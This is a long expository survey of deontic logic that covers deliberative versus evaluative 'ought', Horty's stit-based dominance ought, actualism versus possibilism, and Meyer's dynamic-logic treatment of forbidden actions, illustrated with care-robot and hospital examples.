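Schroeder (2010) gives the fullest defence of this view in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, arguing that "ought" has an evaluative sense, which is about how things would ideally be, and a deliberative sense, which relates an agent to an action. His example is Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health. Larry deserves some luck, so in the evaluative sense he ought to win the lottery, but if he asked for advice, nobody would tell him to win it. The deliberative "ought" bears directly on advice and settles what to do. It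 also requires that the agent can do the action, and it makes the agent accountable for not doing it. Schroeder adds that it is more closely related to obligation than the evaluative "ought".

Horty and Belnap suggested that the ambiguity lies in the words after "ought". "Larry wins the lottery" could describe something Larry does or something that happens to him, and stit can mark the difference. This explains why only one reading requires ability. Schroeder objects that "it ought to be that Larry wins the lottery" contains the same words and should therefore have the same two readings, but seems to have only one.

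Schroeder's other objection is that the deliberative "ought" behaves grammatically like "wants" rather than "seemed". "Bill seemed to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy seemed to be kissed by Bill" mean the same, but "Bill wants to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy wants to be kissed by Bill" do not, because they attribute desires to different people. Similarly, "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill, but "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" cannot. Bill does the kissing in both "ought" sentences, so an ambiguity about who acts would not explain the difference.

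Bronfman and Dowell doubt that the test is reliable. Suppose that either Bill or Mary has to kiss their little sister Lucy goodnight, and they ask their father which of them ought to do it. He answers, "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill." This seems to settle what Bill should do. Without such a context, the passive sentence does not sound much like advice to Bill. Bronfman and Dowell's explanation is that a sentence that draws attention away from an agent is less likely to bring to mind a ranking of how well that agent acts.

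Finlay and Snedegar (2014), in *One ought too many*, also argue for a single "ought" that always applies to a proposition. They rely on contrastivism, which Snedegar, in *Deontic Reasoning Across Contexts*, defines as the view that claims about what ought to be are relative to a set of mutually exclusive alternatives. According to Finlay's (2022) summary, these alternatives explain why there are two readings and why grammar affects which is available. Skibra takes a position in between. He accepts that Horty and Belnap's explanation fails, because verbs like "win" don't have a second, agentive meaning that appears only after "ought". But he thinks English can add an agent to the sentence under "ought" by other means, which gives it a structure much like O[α cstit: A].

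The gambling problem arises whoever is right about this, because it concerns what a formula implies about a choice under uncertainty. It would arise even in a language with two unrelated words for the two oughts, or with no such words. Even if Schroeder is right, that does not settle whether the woman should bet, since a theory of which things "ought" relates need not specify which actions an agent ought to do. The grammatical evidence does matter for translating English sentences into logic. It may also show that the formula has the right structure even though its O is the wrong operator.

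Another of Schroeder's cases does concern logic. A bomber pilot ought to destroy an ammunition factory, but he can only do so by also destroying a school. It seems wrong to conclude that he ought, in the deliberative sense, to destroy the school. The reduction licenses that conclusion, and so does Horty's operator, because any choice that guarantees that the factory is destroyed also guarantees that the school is. Bronfman and Dowell accept the conclusion, provided that the pilot really can't destroy the factory without destroying the school. If they are wrong, the case is a problem for both theories.

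### Duties that someone else may carry out

The oughts discussed so far either belong to nobody or require their owner to act. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* mentions another kind, citing a 1996 paper by Krogh and Herrestad. "It is obligatory for Jones that A" is personal, because the duty is Jones's, but it is not agentive, because A need not be something that Jones does. For example, a parent may have a duty that a child be at school by nine, which can be met by a grandparent taking the child.

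If we write O(α) A for "it is obligatory for α that A", there are four formulas to keep apart:

- O A: it ought to be that A, and nobody in particular has the duty.
- O[α cstit: A]: it ought to be that α sees to it that A, and again nobody in particular has the duty.
- O(α) A: α has a duty that A, whoever brings it about.
- O(α)[α cstit: A]: α has a duty to see to it personally that A.

"It ought to be that she does it" is the Meinong-Chisholm formula. It mentions the agent α only as the one who acts, so it leaves open whose duty this is. "It ought to be that the trainee washes his hands" could express the trainee's duty or the head nurse's.

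The head nurse's duty is hard to express if every obligation must be a duty to see to something oneself. We would have to write that she ought to see to it that the trainee sees to it that his hands are clean. Independence implies that she can do that at the same moment only if it is already settled that his hands will be clean. One solution is to give her earlier duties to train and remind him. Another is to accept O(α) A as it stands, which means giving up the restricted complement thesis for duties like hers.

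In *Ought*, Broome (2013) makes a related distinction between owned oughts, which belong to a particular agent, and unowned ones. Skibra notes that an agent can own an ought in Broome's sense without controlling the outcome. Ownership and agency are therefore separate, although sentences like "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" usually involve both.

The two kinds of personal duty also differ in what counts as fulfilling them. If the care robot had a duty to deliver the medicine itself, it failed in that duty when it stayed idle and the passing nurse dropped the medicine off. But if its duty was only that the medicine be at the bedside by noon, the nurse fulfilled that duty on the robot's behalf without knowing the robot had it.

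## How can comparing choices tell an agent what it ought to do?

The Meinong-Chisholm analysis gets the gambler's case wrong because it ranks histories, whereas Horty's dominance ought ranks her choices. Horty's account still assigns a number to each history, but one choice is better than another only if it does at least as well whatever the other agents are doing.

### Comparing choices state by state

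*Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) explains the idea with a game at a gambling house. Nikolai and Dolokhov each place a coin heads up or tails up at the same moment, and the house pays them an amount in roubles that depends on both coins. We can take the payment in each history as its value.

| | Dolokhov plays heads | Dolokhov plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai plays heads | 10 | 5 |
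| Nikolai plays tails | 9 | 4 |

Nikolai does better with heads whether Dolokhov plays heads (10 against 9) or tails (5 against 4), so he doesn't need to know what Dolokhov is doing. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this kind of argument in the 1950s as the sure-thing principle. If we ignore Dolokhov's choice, heads brings 10 or 5 and tails brings 9 or 4, and neither pair is clearly better, because 9 is more than 5.

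The argument assumes that Nikolai's choice has no effect on Dolokhov's. If Dolokhov could see Nikolai's coin and always played the opposite, heads would bring 5 and tails would bring 9. The independence condition in stit logic guarantees only that every combination of choices is possible. Horty also assumes that Dolokhov would still have made the same choice if Nikolai had chosen differently.

The general definition has these steps:

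1. Each history h has a number, Value(h), which is the same for all agents.
2. A state for α at m is the set of histories that remain when we fix one choice for every other agent. Nikolai has two states, one for each way Dolokhov can play. An agent with nobody else around has a single state, H(m).
3. For sets of histories X and Y, X ≤ Y means that every history in Y is at least as good as every history in X.
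4. Choice K′ weakly dominates choice K, written K ⪯ K′, when K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S in every state S, where K ∩ S contains the histories that are in both K and S.
5. K′ strongly dominates K, written K ≺ K′, when K ⪯ K′ is true and K′ ⪯ K is false.
6. A choice is optimal when no choice available at m strongly dominates it.

If α has finitely many choices, ⊙[α cstit: A] is true at m/h when every optimal choice guarantees A. Horty's strong dominance is close to what game theorists call weak dominance, since it allows ties in some states.

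Nikolai's only optimal choice is heads, so he ought to see to it that his coin is heads up. The woman with five dollars has only one state to consider. In the original bet, gambling leads to 10 or 0 and refraining leads to 5, so neither choice dominates the other and she has no duty to gamble or to refrain. If a win only returns her stake, gambling leads to 5 or 0, so refraining strongly dominates gambling and she ought to refrain. The reduction could not produce this duty.

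A case with two agents can also leave both without a duty. Suppose a patient has slipped down in bed, and a robot and a nurse can each lift her or wait. If both lift, they move her safely. If both wait, she is uncomfortable until more help comes, and if only one lifts, the patient gets hurt.

| | The nurse lifts | The nurse waits |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lifts | 10 | 0 |
| The robot waits | 0 | 6 |

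The robot's better choice is to lift if the nurse lifts and to wait if she waits. Both choices are optimal, so the robot has no duty to lift and no duty to wait. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true of the nurse.

### Which principles hold

The dominance ought obeys several familiar principles:

- Consistency: ⊙[α cstit: A] and ⊙[α cstit: ¬A] are never both true.
- Agglomeration: if ⊙[α cstit: A] and ⊙[α cstit: B] are true, so is ⊙[α cstit: A ∧ B].
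- Closure under consequence: if ⊙[α cstit: A] is true and B follows from A, then ⊙[α cstit: B] is true.
- Ability: if ⊙[α cstit: A] is true, so is ◇[α cstit: A].

When an agent α has finitely many choices, its duties are easy to check. At least one choice is always optimal, because strong dominance cannot form a cycle, and α's duties are whatever every optimal choice guarantees.

Consistency and agglomeration together rule out moral dilemmas. Suppose a nurse has promised to be in two different rooms at noon, and breaking either promise is equally bad. Both choices are then optimal, so she has a duty to be in one room or the other, but no duty to be in either specific room. Someone who thinks she has two real duties and must break one needs a different logic. Because of closure, the dominance ought implies that the bomber pilot has a duty to destroy the school. Closure also makes anything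 settled a duty, unless we add ¬□A to the definition, as dstit does.

The dominance ought and the ought-to-be are logically independent, as the two versions of the bet show, but they cannot contradict each other outright. If α ought to see to it that A, then A is true on at least one of the best histories. If a best history lies in an optimal choice, A is true on it, because every optimal choice guarantees A. If it lies in any other choice, some optimal choice dominates that choice and so contains an equally good history, where A is also true. So it cannot also be true that it ought to be that ¬A.

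### When no choice is best

With infinitely many choices, there may be no optimal one. Suppose an agent can name any whole number, and the value of the resulting history is the number named. No choice is optimal, because naming a larger number is always better. If we kept the simple definition, "every optimal choice guarantees A" would be true for any A, even a contradiction, because there would be no optimal choice to serve as a counterexample.

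Horty's general definition avoids this by looking at what happens as the choices improve. ⊙[α cstit: A] is true when, for every choice K that does not guarantee A, there is a choice K′ such that:

- K′ strongly dominates K
- K′ guarantees A
- every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees A

The agent ought to name a number above 1,000 because any number up to 1,000 is worse than 1,001, and every number at least as good as 1,001 is also above 1,000. It has no duty to name an even number. Every odd number has a better even number, but there is always a still better odd one. The last condition excludes such cases. When α has finitely many choices, the general definition gives the same results as the simple one.

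### Does duty depend on what others actually do?

Act utilitarians usually count an action as right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Horty distinguishes the dominance version of this view from what he calls orthodox act utilitarianism, which compares α's choices only in the state that the other agents actually bring about. In the lifting example, the orthodox view implies that the robot ought to lift if the nurse is lifting, and ought to wait if she is waiting. So an orthodox ought, unlike a dominance ought, can be true on one history through m and false on another.

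The orthodox view seems right when we look back. If the nurse lifted, the robot waited and the patient got hurt, it is strange to deny that the robot ought to have lifted too. The robot's choice could not have changed the nurse's, so her choice was part of the situation it faced. Before the event, though, it isn't settled what the nurse will do, and the robot can learn from the orthodox view only that it ought to lift if she lifts. The dominance ought therefore seems suited to working out what an agent's own options require, while the orthodox ought seems suited to judging how well the agent's choice fitted what others did.

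The orthodox ought can remove duties that dominance gives, as well as add new ones. Suppose that, in the bet where a win only returns the stake, another player decides how the coin lands. Refraining dominates gambling. But if the other player in fact chooses the winning side, the woman ends up with five dollars either way, so on the orthodox view she has no duty to refrain.

Under orthodox act utilitarianism, everyone can also do the right thing and still get a poor result. If the robot and the nurse both wait, each has done the best thing given what the other did, but the outcome is worth 6 when they could have had 10. Problems of this kind motivated Regan's *Utilitarianism and co-operation*, which set out to dissolve what earlier writers had taken for a contradiction within utilitarianism. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, objects that act utilitarians treat other people's conduct as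 a fixed fact to react to. Many of those people are also trying to work out what they ought to do, so moral reasons partly determine the facts each person reacts to.

Hayward's point also creates difficulties for dominance. Suppose we change the numbers so that the nurse can manage alone at some risk to her back:

| | The nurse lifts | The nurse waits |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lifts | 10 | 0 |
| The robot waits | 5 | 3 |

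For the nurse, lifting now dominates waiting, so she ought to lift. If she does, the robot should obviously help. But the robot still has no duty to lift, because it would do better to wait if she waited. The definition counts that possibility fully, even though the nurse would be failing in her duty.

### Professor Procrastinate

A similar question arises when the value of a choice depends on what the agent will do later. Suppose Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He could accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he won't write it. Let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0. Ought he to accept?

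According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), possibilists hold that people ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over the rest of their lives. On this view, Procrastinate ought to accept because he can accept and write. Actualists compare what would in fact happen after each act. They hold that he ought to decline, because accepting would lead to an outcome with a value of 0 and declining to one with a value of 5.

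The main objection to possibilism is that Procrastinate will bring about the worst outcome if he acts on his duty to accept, and we can make that outcome as terrible as we like. Possibilists answer that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write. Critics add that a friend who knew him well would advise him to decline. Fred Feldman replies that giving advice is itself an act, and that the best advice to give can be false. For example, if a child always does the opposite of what we say, and many lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell the child to turn left.

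Actualism seems to let people escape duties because of their own faults. Some versions also produce duties that a person cannot fulfil together. Procrastinate ought to accept and write, because that would lead to an outcome valued at 10, but he also ought to decline, because he wouldn't write if he accepted. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended this result in 1986, in a passage that the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces. They argued that he can still do everything he ought to do, because if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after accepting, and the duty to decline would disappear.

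This shows that he can end up with no unfulfilled duty, but the two duties still conflict while he has both. This approach also requires giving up closure, since he ought to accept and write but not to accept. In *Inheritance*, Blumberg and Hawthorne identify one observation that casts doubt on closure and another that strongly supports it, and argue that existing accounts of "ought" cannot adequately resolve the tension. Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) avoided the conflicting duties by counting as options only the acts that agents would perform if they now wanted to. If nothing Procrastinate wants today would make him write next month, accepting and writing is not one of his options today.

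In a stit model, Procrastinate has two moments of choice. At m1 he accepts or declines, and if he accepts, he reaches m2, where he writes or doesn't. Accepting leaves histories worth 10 and 0, and declining leaves one worth 5. These are the same values as in the five-dollar bet, so he has no duty at m1 under the dominance ought. The dominance ought treats his later choice like a coin toss, which is a poor model of him because he can get the 10 through two choices of his own.

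Horty deals with this in the chapter *Strategic Oughts* (2001). A strategy is a function that assigns to each moment one of the actions available there, and the strategic ought compares whole strategies:

| Choice at m1 | Choice at m2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Write | 10 |
| Accept | Do not write | 0 |
| Decline | Either, since he never reaches m2 | 5 |

The best strategy is to accept and write, so Procrastinate strategically ought to do both. Closure still holds for this strategic ought, so Procrastinate also ought to accept, as possibilists hold.

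Horty's conditional ought can express the other verdict. It compares choices using only the histories on which a given condition is true. If Procrastinate writes no review, accepting leads to a value of 0 and declining to a value of 5, so under that condition he ought to decline. Together with the unconditional verdict, this gives the pair of duties that possibilists proposed in reply to the worst-outcome objection. The orthodox ought has the same form, with the other agents' actual choices as the condition.

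An actualist will say that the condition is true, so Procrastinate ought to decline. But branching time makes this hard to justify. At m1 it is not settled that he won't write. If he declines, the actual history never reaches m2, and nothing in the tree determines what he would have done there. Actualism needs a fact about what he would have done, and anyone who thinks that freedom requires an open future has reason to doubt that there is one. *Probabilism* offers a solution that is compatible with an open future. We might, for instance, give him a one-in-ten chance of writing if he accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 1, and declining is clearly better. This probability seems closer to what his friend knows about him than a guarantee that he will fail or a mere possibility that he won't.

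### Adding probabilities

Probabilities would help with other cases too. None of the care robot's three choices in the pharmacy dominates another, so the robot has no duty to make any particular one. This would be true even if a nurse stepped in for an idle robot only one time in a million. Bartha, reviewing Horty's book, noted that its framework could not represent such probabilities.

The simplest of Bartha's later extensions concerns chance events that happen at the same moment as the agent's choice. If a tossed coin replaces Dolokhov in the game at the gambling house, Nikolai loses his duty to play heads, because Horty defines states only by the choices of other agents. Bartha lets the coin define states as well, which restores the duty. This works only if the toss happens whatever Nikolai does, because if someone tosses the coin only after he plays heads, there is no result to hold fixed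 when he plays tails.

Bartha also defined stronger oughts by changing how we compare two choices when neither dominates the other. Under the maximin ought, the choice with the better worst case ranks higher. Under the expectation ought, the choice with the higher expected value does, given the chances of the possible outcomes. An agent can have a duty of this second kind even when the exact values are unknown. For example, if a bet at even odds is worth at least 9 after a win and at least 2 after a loss, its expected value is at least 5.5, so the agent ought to take it instead of keeping 5.

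The two oughts give the care robot opposite duties. Here are the values from the earlier example, treating the nurse's help as a chance event:

| Choice | Possible values | Worst case | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lift | 9 or −1 | −1 | 8 |
| Charger | 10 or 0 | 0 | 9 |

The robot ought to take the corridor under the maximin ought, but stay on its charger under the expectation ought. The dominance ought doesn't decide between these options, and any stronger theory has to take a position on risk. The expectation ought also depends on chances that may be hard to justify. Bartha had in mind devices like coins and dice, whose chances we understand better than those of a nurse's choices.

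Choosing at random can be a duty in some games. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin. One wins a dollar from the other if the sides match, and loses a dollar if they don't. Neither heads nor tails dominates the other. If a player can use a device that shows heads with probability p, the worst-case expected value of using it is −|2p − 1| dollars. This is highest, at 0, when p is one half. Bartha's equilibrium ought therefore requires each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

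### Whose values, and do we need them?

All these oughts depend on numbers assigned to histories. According to Ramírez Abarca, Horty leaves open what the numbers measure, which might be the agents' total welfare, their average welfare, or something that depends on how welfare is distributed. But each history has only one number, and Bartha argued in a review that only a utilitarian can justify this. The problem arises even in the five-dollar bet, where the bookmaker loses whatever the woman wins. If the bookmaker's money counts as much as hers, all three histories are equally good and the example no longer works.

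A single number also excludes some conflicts between individuals and groups. Horty proved that if a group's joint choice is right by the orthodox standard, so is each member's choice. Bartha objected that this rules out the prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by abandoning the arrangement that is best for everyone together. He proposed giving each agent its own ranking and allowing some histories to be incomparable. Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga have since developed stit models in which each agent has a separate utility for each outcome.

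Even with separate utilities, this approach derives duties from the value of outcomes. Many people would say the robot must not force a pill on a patient, whatever the results, because she has a right to refuse it. We could give a very low value to every history in which the robot forces the pill on her, but that value would only record a judgement we reached on other grounds.

*A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (Van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) presents a logic of choices, duties and time whose models do without utilities. It also shows how to turn these models into utilitarian ones without changing which formulas are valid.

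A simple construction for a single moment shows why this is possible. We mark at least one of each agent's choices as acceptable, and say that an agent ought to see to it that A when all of that agent's acceptable choices guarantee A. The marks may come from rights, promises or hospital rules. We then define the value of a history as the number of agents who make an acceptable choice on it. If we hold the other agents' choices fixed, an acceptable choice by an agent α is worth exactly one more than an unacceptable one. The optimal choices are therefore exactly the acceptable ones, and the dominance ought gives the same duties as the marks.

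Lyon and van Berkel use this kind of equivalence to reason about the dominance ought without mentioning utilities. Their proof-search program can check whether a choice complies with a given set of duties, or whether an agent can still fulfil all of them together, without information about where the duties came from. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can therefore use the logic of the dominance ought, but must supply another account of which choices are acceptable.

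## What changes when duties apply to actions instead of results?

Unlike stit, dynamic logic can forbid an action by name, such as using the lift during a fire alarm. But we then need to explain what makes an action forbidden. In 1988, John-Jules Meyer proposed that an action is forbidden if it leads to a violation. Many of the later difficulties concern whether the violation belongs to the state the action ends in, a single step, or the whole course of action.

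### Actions as programs

Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) has both sentences and names for actions. A model, as *Metatheory of actions* defines it, has a set of states, a relation between states for each simple action, and a list of the states where each atomic sentence is true. The relation for "lift" connects each state to the states that using the lift there might lead to. Simple actions combine into longer ones:

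- a; b means doing a and then b.
- a + b means doing a or b.

The sentence [a]A is true in a state when A holds after every execution of action a from that state, and ⟨a⟩A is true when A holds after at least one. If the robot cannot do a in that state, [a]A is true for any A, because there is no execution after which A fails.

Meyer took the idea of a violation from Alan Ross Anderson. In 1958 Anderson added a constant V to ordinary modal logic, meaning that something bad has happened or that someone has broken a rule. "It ought to be that A" then becomes "necessarily, if A is false, V is true". As Meyer recalls in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), this reduction had many unwanted consequences. Earlier writers had also tended to use sentences in their formulas but actions in their examples. He therefore moved V into dynamic logic:

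- F a, "a is forbidden", means [a]V.
- P a, "a is permitted", means ¬F a, which is equivalent to ⟨a⟩¬V.
- O a, "a is obligatory", means F(not-a), or [not-a]V.

Suppose the fire alarm is ringing and the robot is in the pharmacy with a dose. It can do exactly one of three things.

| Action | Where the robot may end up | V if the dose is routine? | V if the dose is urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | On the ward, or stuck between floors | Yes, in both cases | Yes, in both cases |
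| Corridor | On the ward | No | No |
| Wait | In the pharmacy | No | Yes |

With a routine dose, taking the lift is forbidden, while taking the corridor and waiting are both permitted. Taking the corridor is not obligatory, because waiting also avoids a violation (V). With an urgent dose, waiting and taking the lift both lead to V, so taking the corridor is obligatory.

The lift and the corridor can both bring the robot to the same spot on the ward, but they must lead to different states, since V is true in one and false in the other. So although Meyer's norms apply to actions, whether an action is wrong still depends on the state afterwards, and that state has to record how the robot got there.

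Researchers still use reductions of this general kind. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) compares actions by the expected deontic value of what follows them, and gives rules for translating any formula that contains an ought into one that doesn't. If two actions tie for best, it can be true of each that the agent ought to do it, whereas the dominance ought would require only that the agent do one or the other.

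### What counts as not doing something

The definition of O depends on "not-a", which is hard to define. The simplest proposal is that not-a connects every pair of states that a does not connect. This includes changes that no action could produce, such as the robot jumping from the pharmacy to the roof. It also excludes some real alternatives. If the stairs and the corridor lead to the same state, taking the stairs would not count as a way of not taking the corridor.

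Meyer avoided the second problem by defining negation through the names of actions. In his system, a step is a non-empty set of simple actions that the agent performs together. If the only simple actions are "lift" and "announce", the possible steps are {lift}, {announce} and {lift, announce}. "Lift" covers {lift} and {lift, announce}, and "not-lift" covers only {announce}. Since no step is empty, doing nothing needs its own name, such as "wait".

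Sequences need a further rule. Suppose the robot must scan a patient's wristband and then hand over the pill. It can fail by not scanning, or by scanning and then not handing over the pill. In general, not-(a; b) is the same as not-a + (a; not-b). A choice is forbidden when both options are, and F(a; b) is equivalent to [a]F b. With some restrictions on the actions involved, this gives:

1. O(a; b) means F(not-(a; b)).
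2. By the rule for sequences, this is F(not-a + (a; not-b)).
3. This is equivalent to F(not-a) ∧ F(a; not-b).
4. So O(a; b) is equivalent to O a ∧ [a]O b.

The robot has a duty to scan and then hand over the pill exactly when it has a duty to scan and, after scanning, will have a duty to hand over the pill. Not everyone accepts Meyer's account of negation. Ju and van Eijck's *To Do Something Else* presents two deontic logics that differ in how they formalise refraining from an action.

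To make negation manageable, Meyer let "a" stand for every course of action that begins with a, whatever comes later. "Lift" and "lift, or lift and then beep" therefore cover the same courses of action. In 2008 Anglberger showed that if we may always replace one such term with the other, F a implies [a]F b for any action b. This is because F a becomes equivalent to F(a + (a; b)), and so to F a ∧ F(a; b).

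If the robot wrongly takes the lift, everything it might do next is forbidden, including getting out, calling for help and staying put. We therefore can't give it sensible contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that apply after an agent has violated another duty. The problem gets worse if we add the reasonable principle that an agent always has something permitted to do. No action that the robot can perform could then be forbidden, because performing a forbidden action would lead to a state where nothing is permitted.

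Meyer replied that his 1988 system does not allow the replacement, and that he had pointed out the danger in 1989. The system checks for V after one step for a, and after two for a; b, so the two terms are not interchangeable. This answers Anglberger's objection to the original system, but the checking rule has an odd effect. Suppose every step takes one minute. A minute has passed after "lift" and after "not-lift", but "lift + not-lift" excludes nothing, so the system treats it as taking no steps. The standard law that [a + b]A is equivalent to [a]A ∧ [b]A therefore fails. Many later systems avoid this problem by allowing negation only for simple actions, which seems a small loss for most rules a ward would need.

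### The end, the steps and the past

Meyer's original system has nearly the opposite problem when a violation does not last. Suppose the robot forces a pill on a patient and then returns to its charger, where V is false. P(a; b) is equivalent to ⟨a⟩P b, so if returning to the charger is permitted after forcing the pill, the whole sequence is permitted. Ron van der Meyden made this objection with the example of someone who kills the president and then opens a door.

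Making V permanent would block this result, but only by making every later action forbidden. Frank Dignum, Meyer and Roel Wieringa proposed in 1994 to look at whether an action changes V:

| Before the action | After the action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | Violation | Makes things worse |
| No violation | No violation | Indifferent |
| Violation | Violation | Indifferent |
| Violation | No violation | Makes things better |

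Under the 1988 definition, a robot stuck in the lift is forbidden to beep because V is still true after the beep, whereas in the table the beep is indifferent. The three also gave each norm its own violation constant, so that a system can record which rule the robot broke. The logic can then express several kinds of contrary-to-duty obligation and their timing. For example, a robot that visits a ward may have to announce the visit beforehand, during it or afterwards, and a robot that stays away may have to make no announcement.

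In *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, van der Meyden judges the steps of an action instead of its final state. His models mark some single steps as permitted, or "green", and a sequence is green only if every step in it is. Forcing the pill is not a green step, so returning to the charger afterwards cannot make the sequence permitted.

Judging each action separately may still miss wrongs that depend on the order or combination of actions. *Normative Properties of Sequential Actions* (Ju and Nygren, 2023) points out that it is commonly forbidden to drink and then drive, but not to drive and then drink. It also uses an example from Bales and Benn, in which Kwame may give each of his twin daughters any amount of pocket money up to £10. He gives one £1 and the other £10. Each amount is acceptable on its own, but treating the twins so unequally is not.

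In Ju and Nygren's logic, an action is a set of paths, which are finite sequences of states. A model specifies which continuations are legal and which are illegal, given the path so far. An action b is permitted after a if every way of doing b after a is legal, and prohibited after a if at least one way is illegal. A designer can then choose how the parts of a sequence affect the whole, for example by requiring that an illegal path stay illegal however it continues. Ju and Nygren call the resulting principle "excluded Robin Hood", because if it is forbidden to take money from the rich, it is also forbidden to take it and then give it to the poor. Under three other conditions, if b is always possible after a, then doing a and then b (written a; b) is permitted exactly when a is permitted and b is permitted after a.

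Drinking and driving is not a clear counterexample to Meyer's system, though. In that system, F(drink; drive) is equivalent to [drink]F drive, which is compatible with a sober person being permitted to drive. The states only have to record who has been drinking, just as the state in a Markov decision process has to include the time if a duty depends on it. Ju and Nygren's approach saves the designer from having to work out in advance which parts of the past to record.

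In another, harder example of theirs, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but not infinitely many, so no single piece takes her over the limit. Ju and Nygren's logic cannot represent her forbidden sequence either, because its paths are finite.

### Permission to choose

If a nurse tells the robot that it may take the corridor or the lift, the robot can reasonably conclude that it may take either one. Meyer's permission operator P does not support this inference. P a implies P(a + b), so if the corridor is permitted, "the corridor or the lift" is permitted too, even during a fire alarm, when the lift is forbidden. P is also very weak when an action has several possible outcomes. Racing a trolley down a crowded corridor is permitted if it might not hit anyone.

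A stronger permission requires that no execution of a lead to a violation, written [a]¬V. A choice is then strongly permitted exactly when both options are. But strong permission to do a also implies strong permission to do a while doing anything else. If the robot may enter a patient's room at night, it may also enter while vacuuming. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa solved this by stating a context for each permission, which in this case would exclude vacuuming. Van der Meyden's logic can express both free choice permission and permission as the absence of a prohibition.

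Krister Segerberg had already made free choice an axiom in a simpler logic of the early 1980s. Castro, Cassano, Fervari and colleagues (2021) describe its models in *Deontic Action Logics via Algebra*. Each model has a set of possible events, some permitted, some forbidden, and none both. An action is a set of events, and it is permitted if all its events are permitted and forbidden if all its events are forbidden. Because the logic has no sequences of actions, not-a can be defined simply as the set of events outside a.

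Suppose that "enter" covers two events, entering quietly and entering while vacuuming, and that the first is permitted and the second is forbidden. Then entering as such is neither permitted nor forbidden, but entering without vacuuming is permitted. This seems right, although it means very few everyday actions are permitted without qualification. Castro and colleagues illustrate the notation with a formula that denies permission to drink while driving. In this logic, it follows that driving is not permitted either, unless we add "without drinking".

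Pablo Castro and Tom Maibaum developed this approach in 2009. *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) describes one such logic, which combines permissions with the operator [a]. Permission is a basic notion in this logic, and its interpretation does not depend on [a] or on a violation constant. Taking the lift can therefore be forbidden and taking the corridor permitted even if both lead to the same state. The drawback is that an action's effects no longer determine whether it is permitted, so the designer has to specify both.

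Castro and colleagues treat actions and sentences as two algebras, with permission and prohibition as functions from the action algebra to the sentence algebra. They prove that Segerberg's axioms are sound and complete for these structures. The algebraic form makes it easier to change one part, such as the operations on actions, and keep the rest. *Deontic Action Logics* (2025) continues this modular approach.

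### Actions as means

Some norms forbid using a particular action to get a particular result, without forbidding the action or the result by itself. Van Berkel (2023) calls these norms of instrumentality in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, and gives the rule against insider trading as an example. In a simplified version of the law, people may use non-public information and may make a profit on the stock market, but may not use the information to make the profit.

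A first attempt at this kind of prohibition is [a](A → V), which makes every execution of a that ends with A a violation. This is weaker than both a ban on a and a general ban on A. But under this formula, a trader who uses the information for something else and profits by coincidence also commits a violation. Van Berkel therefore starts from von Wright's theory of action, in which an agent must make a difference to the result. An agent produces A by doing a if A is true at every next moment that could follow a, and false at some next moment that could follow not doing a. Like dstit, this test combines a guarantee with the possibility of a different result, but it applies to a named action.

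Van Berkel's logic uses Anderson's and Meyer's reductions along with a third, which replaces [a]A with the statement that A holds at every possible next moment where the agent has just done a. The logic has a separate sentence for each action and agent, meaning that the agent has just done that action, so it can distinguish a surgeon's use of a scalpel from a nurse's.

An invented hospital protocol combines the three types of norm. Surgeons must use a prescribed scalpel to make necessary incisions, nurses assisting them must not use scalpels unless the situation is dire, and everyone must preserve hygiene. The first is a norm of instrumentality. It does not require surgeons to use the scalpel for other purposes or to make the incision by any means available.

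### Rules for states and rules for actions

A hospital ward might have one rule that the medicine cupboard ought to be locked and another that the robot must not open it without a nurse's approval. The first is a static constraint, which applies to states, and the second is a dynamic constraint, which applies to actions. If the lock fails overnight, the state violates the first rule, but no agent has done anything forbidden. If the robot opens the cupboard without approval and then locks it again, the final state is fine, but the robot has broken the second rule. A designer who included only one of the rules would miss one of these violations.

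D'Altan, Meyer and Wieringa combined norms for states and norms for actions in 1996, using Anderson's reduction for states and Meyer's for actions. They argued that norms for states do not reduce to norms for actions, and used the combined models to refute some earlier informal attempts at such a reduction.

Databases provided an early use for dynamic constraints. In an example from Meyer's work with Hans Weigand and Wieringa, a customer violates a norm by taking a bank balance below zero. If the balance is n and the change is m, a simplified version of the rule is:

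(balance = n ∧ n + m < 0 ∧ ¬V) → [change the balance by m]V

If the account holds £40, withdrawing £60 makes m equal to −60, so V is true afterwards. The rule does not make the withdrawal impossible, so the software can carry it out, record the violation and respond, perhaps by charging a fee. This is useful when people or other programs should follow a constraint but the designer can't, or doesn't want to, prevent every breach.

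The two kinds of rule can conflict. Marek Sergot and Robert Craven colour states and transitions green or red separately, and require that a green transition from a green state always lead to a green state. The two cupboard rules fail this test if opening the cupboard with approval counts as green, because the robot would follow one rule while bringing about a state that the other forbids. The designer would need to add an exception to the first rule for approved openings. An automatic check could catch this conflict before the robot faces it.

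### Choosing between stit and dynamic logic

Neither family can replace the other without additions. The table compares stit, as defined earlier, with basic PDL plus Meyer's norms.

| What we want to express | Stit | Dynamic logic |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on one way of getting a result | Only through another result that stands in for it | Directly |
| A duty to secure a result by any means | Directly | By listing suitable actions |
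| A duty to do things in a certain order | With temporal operators | Directly, as a; b |
| What an agent is doing now | Directly | Only what would follow if the agent did something |
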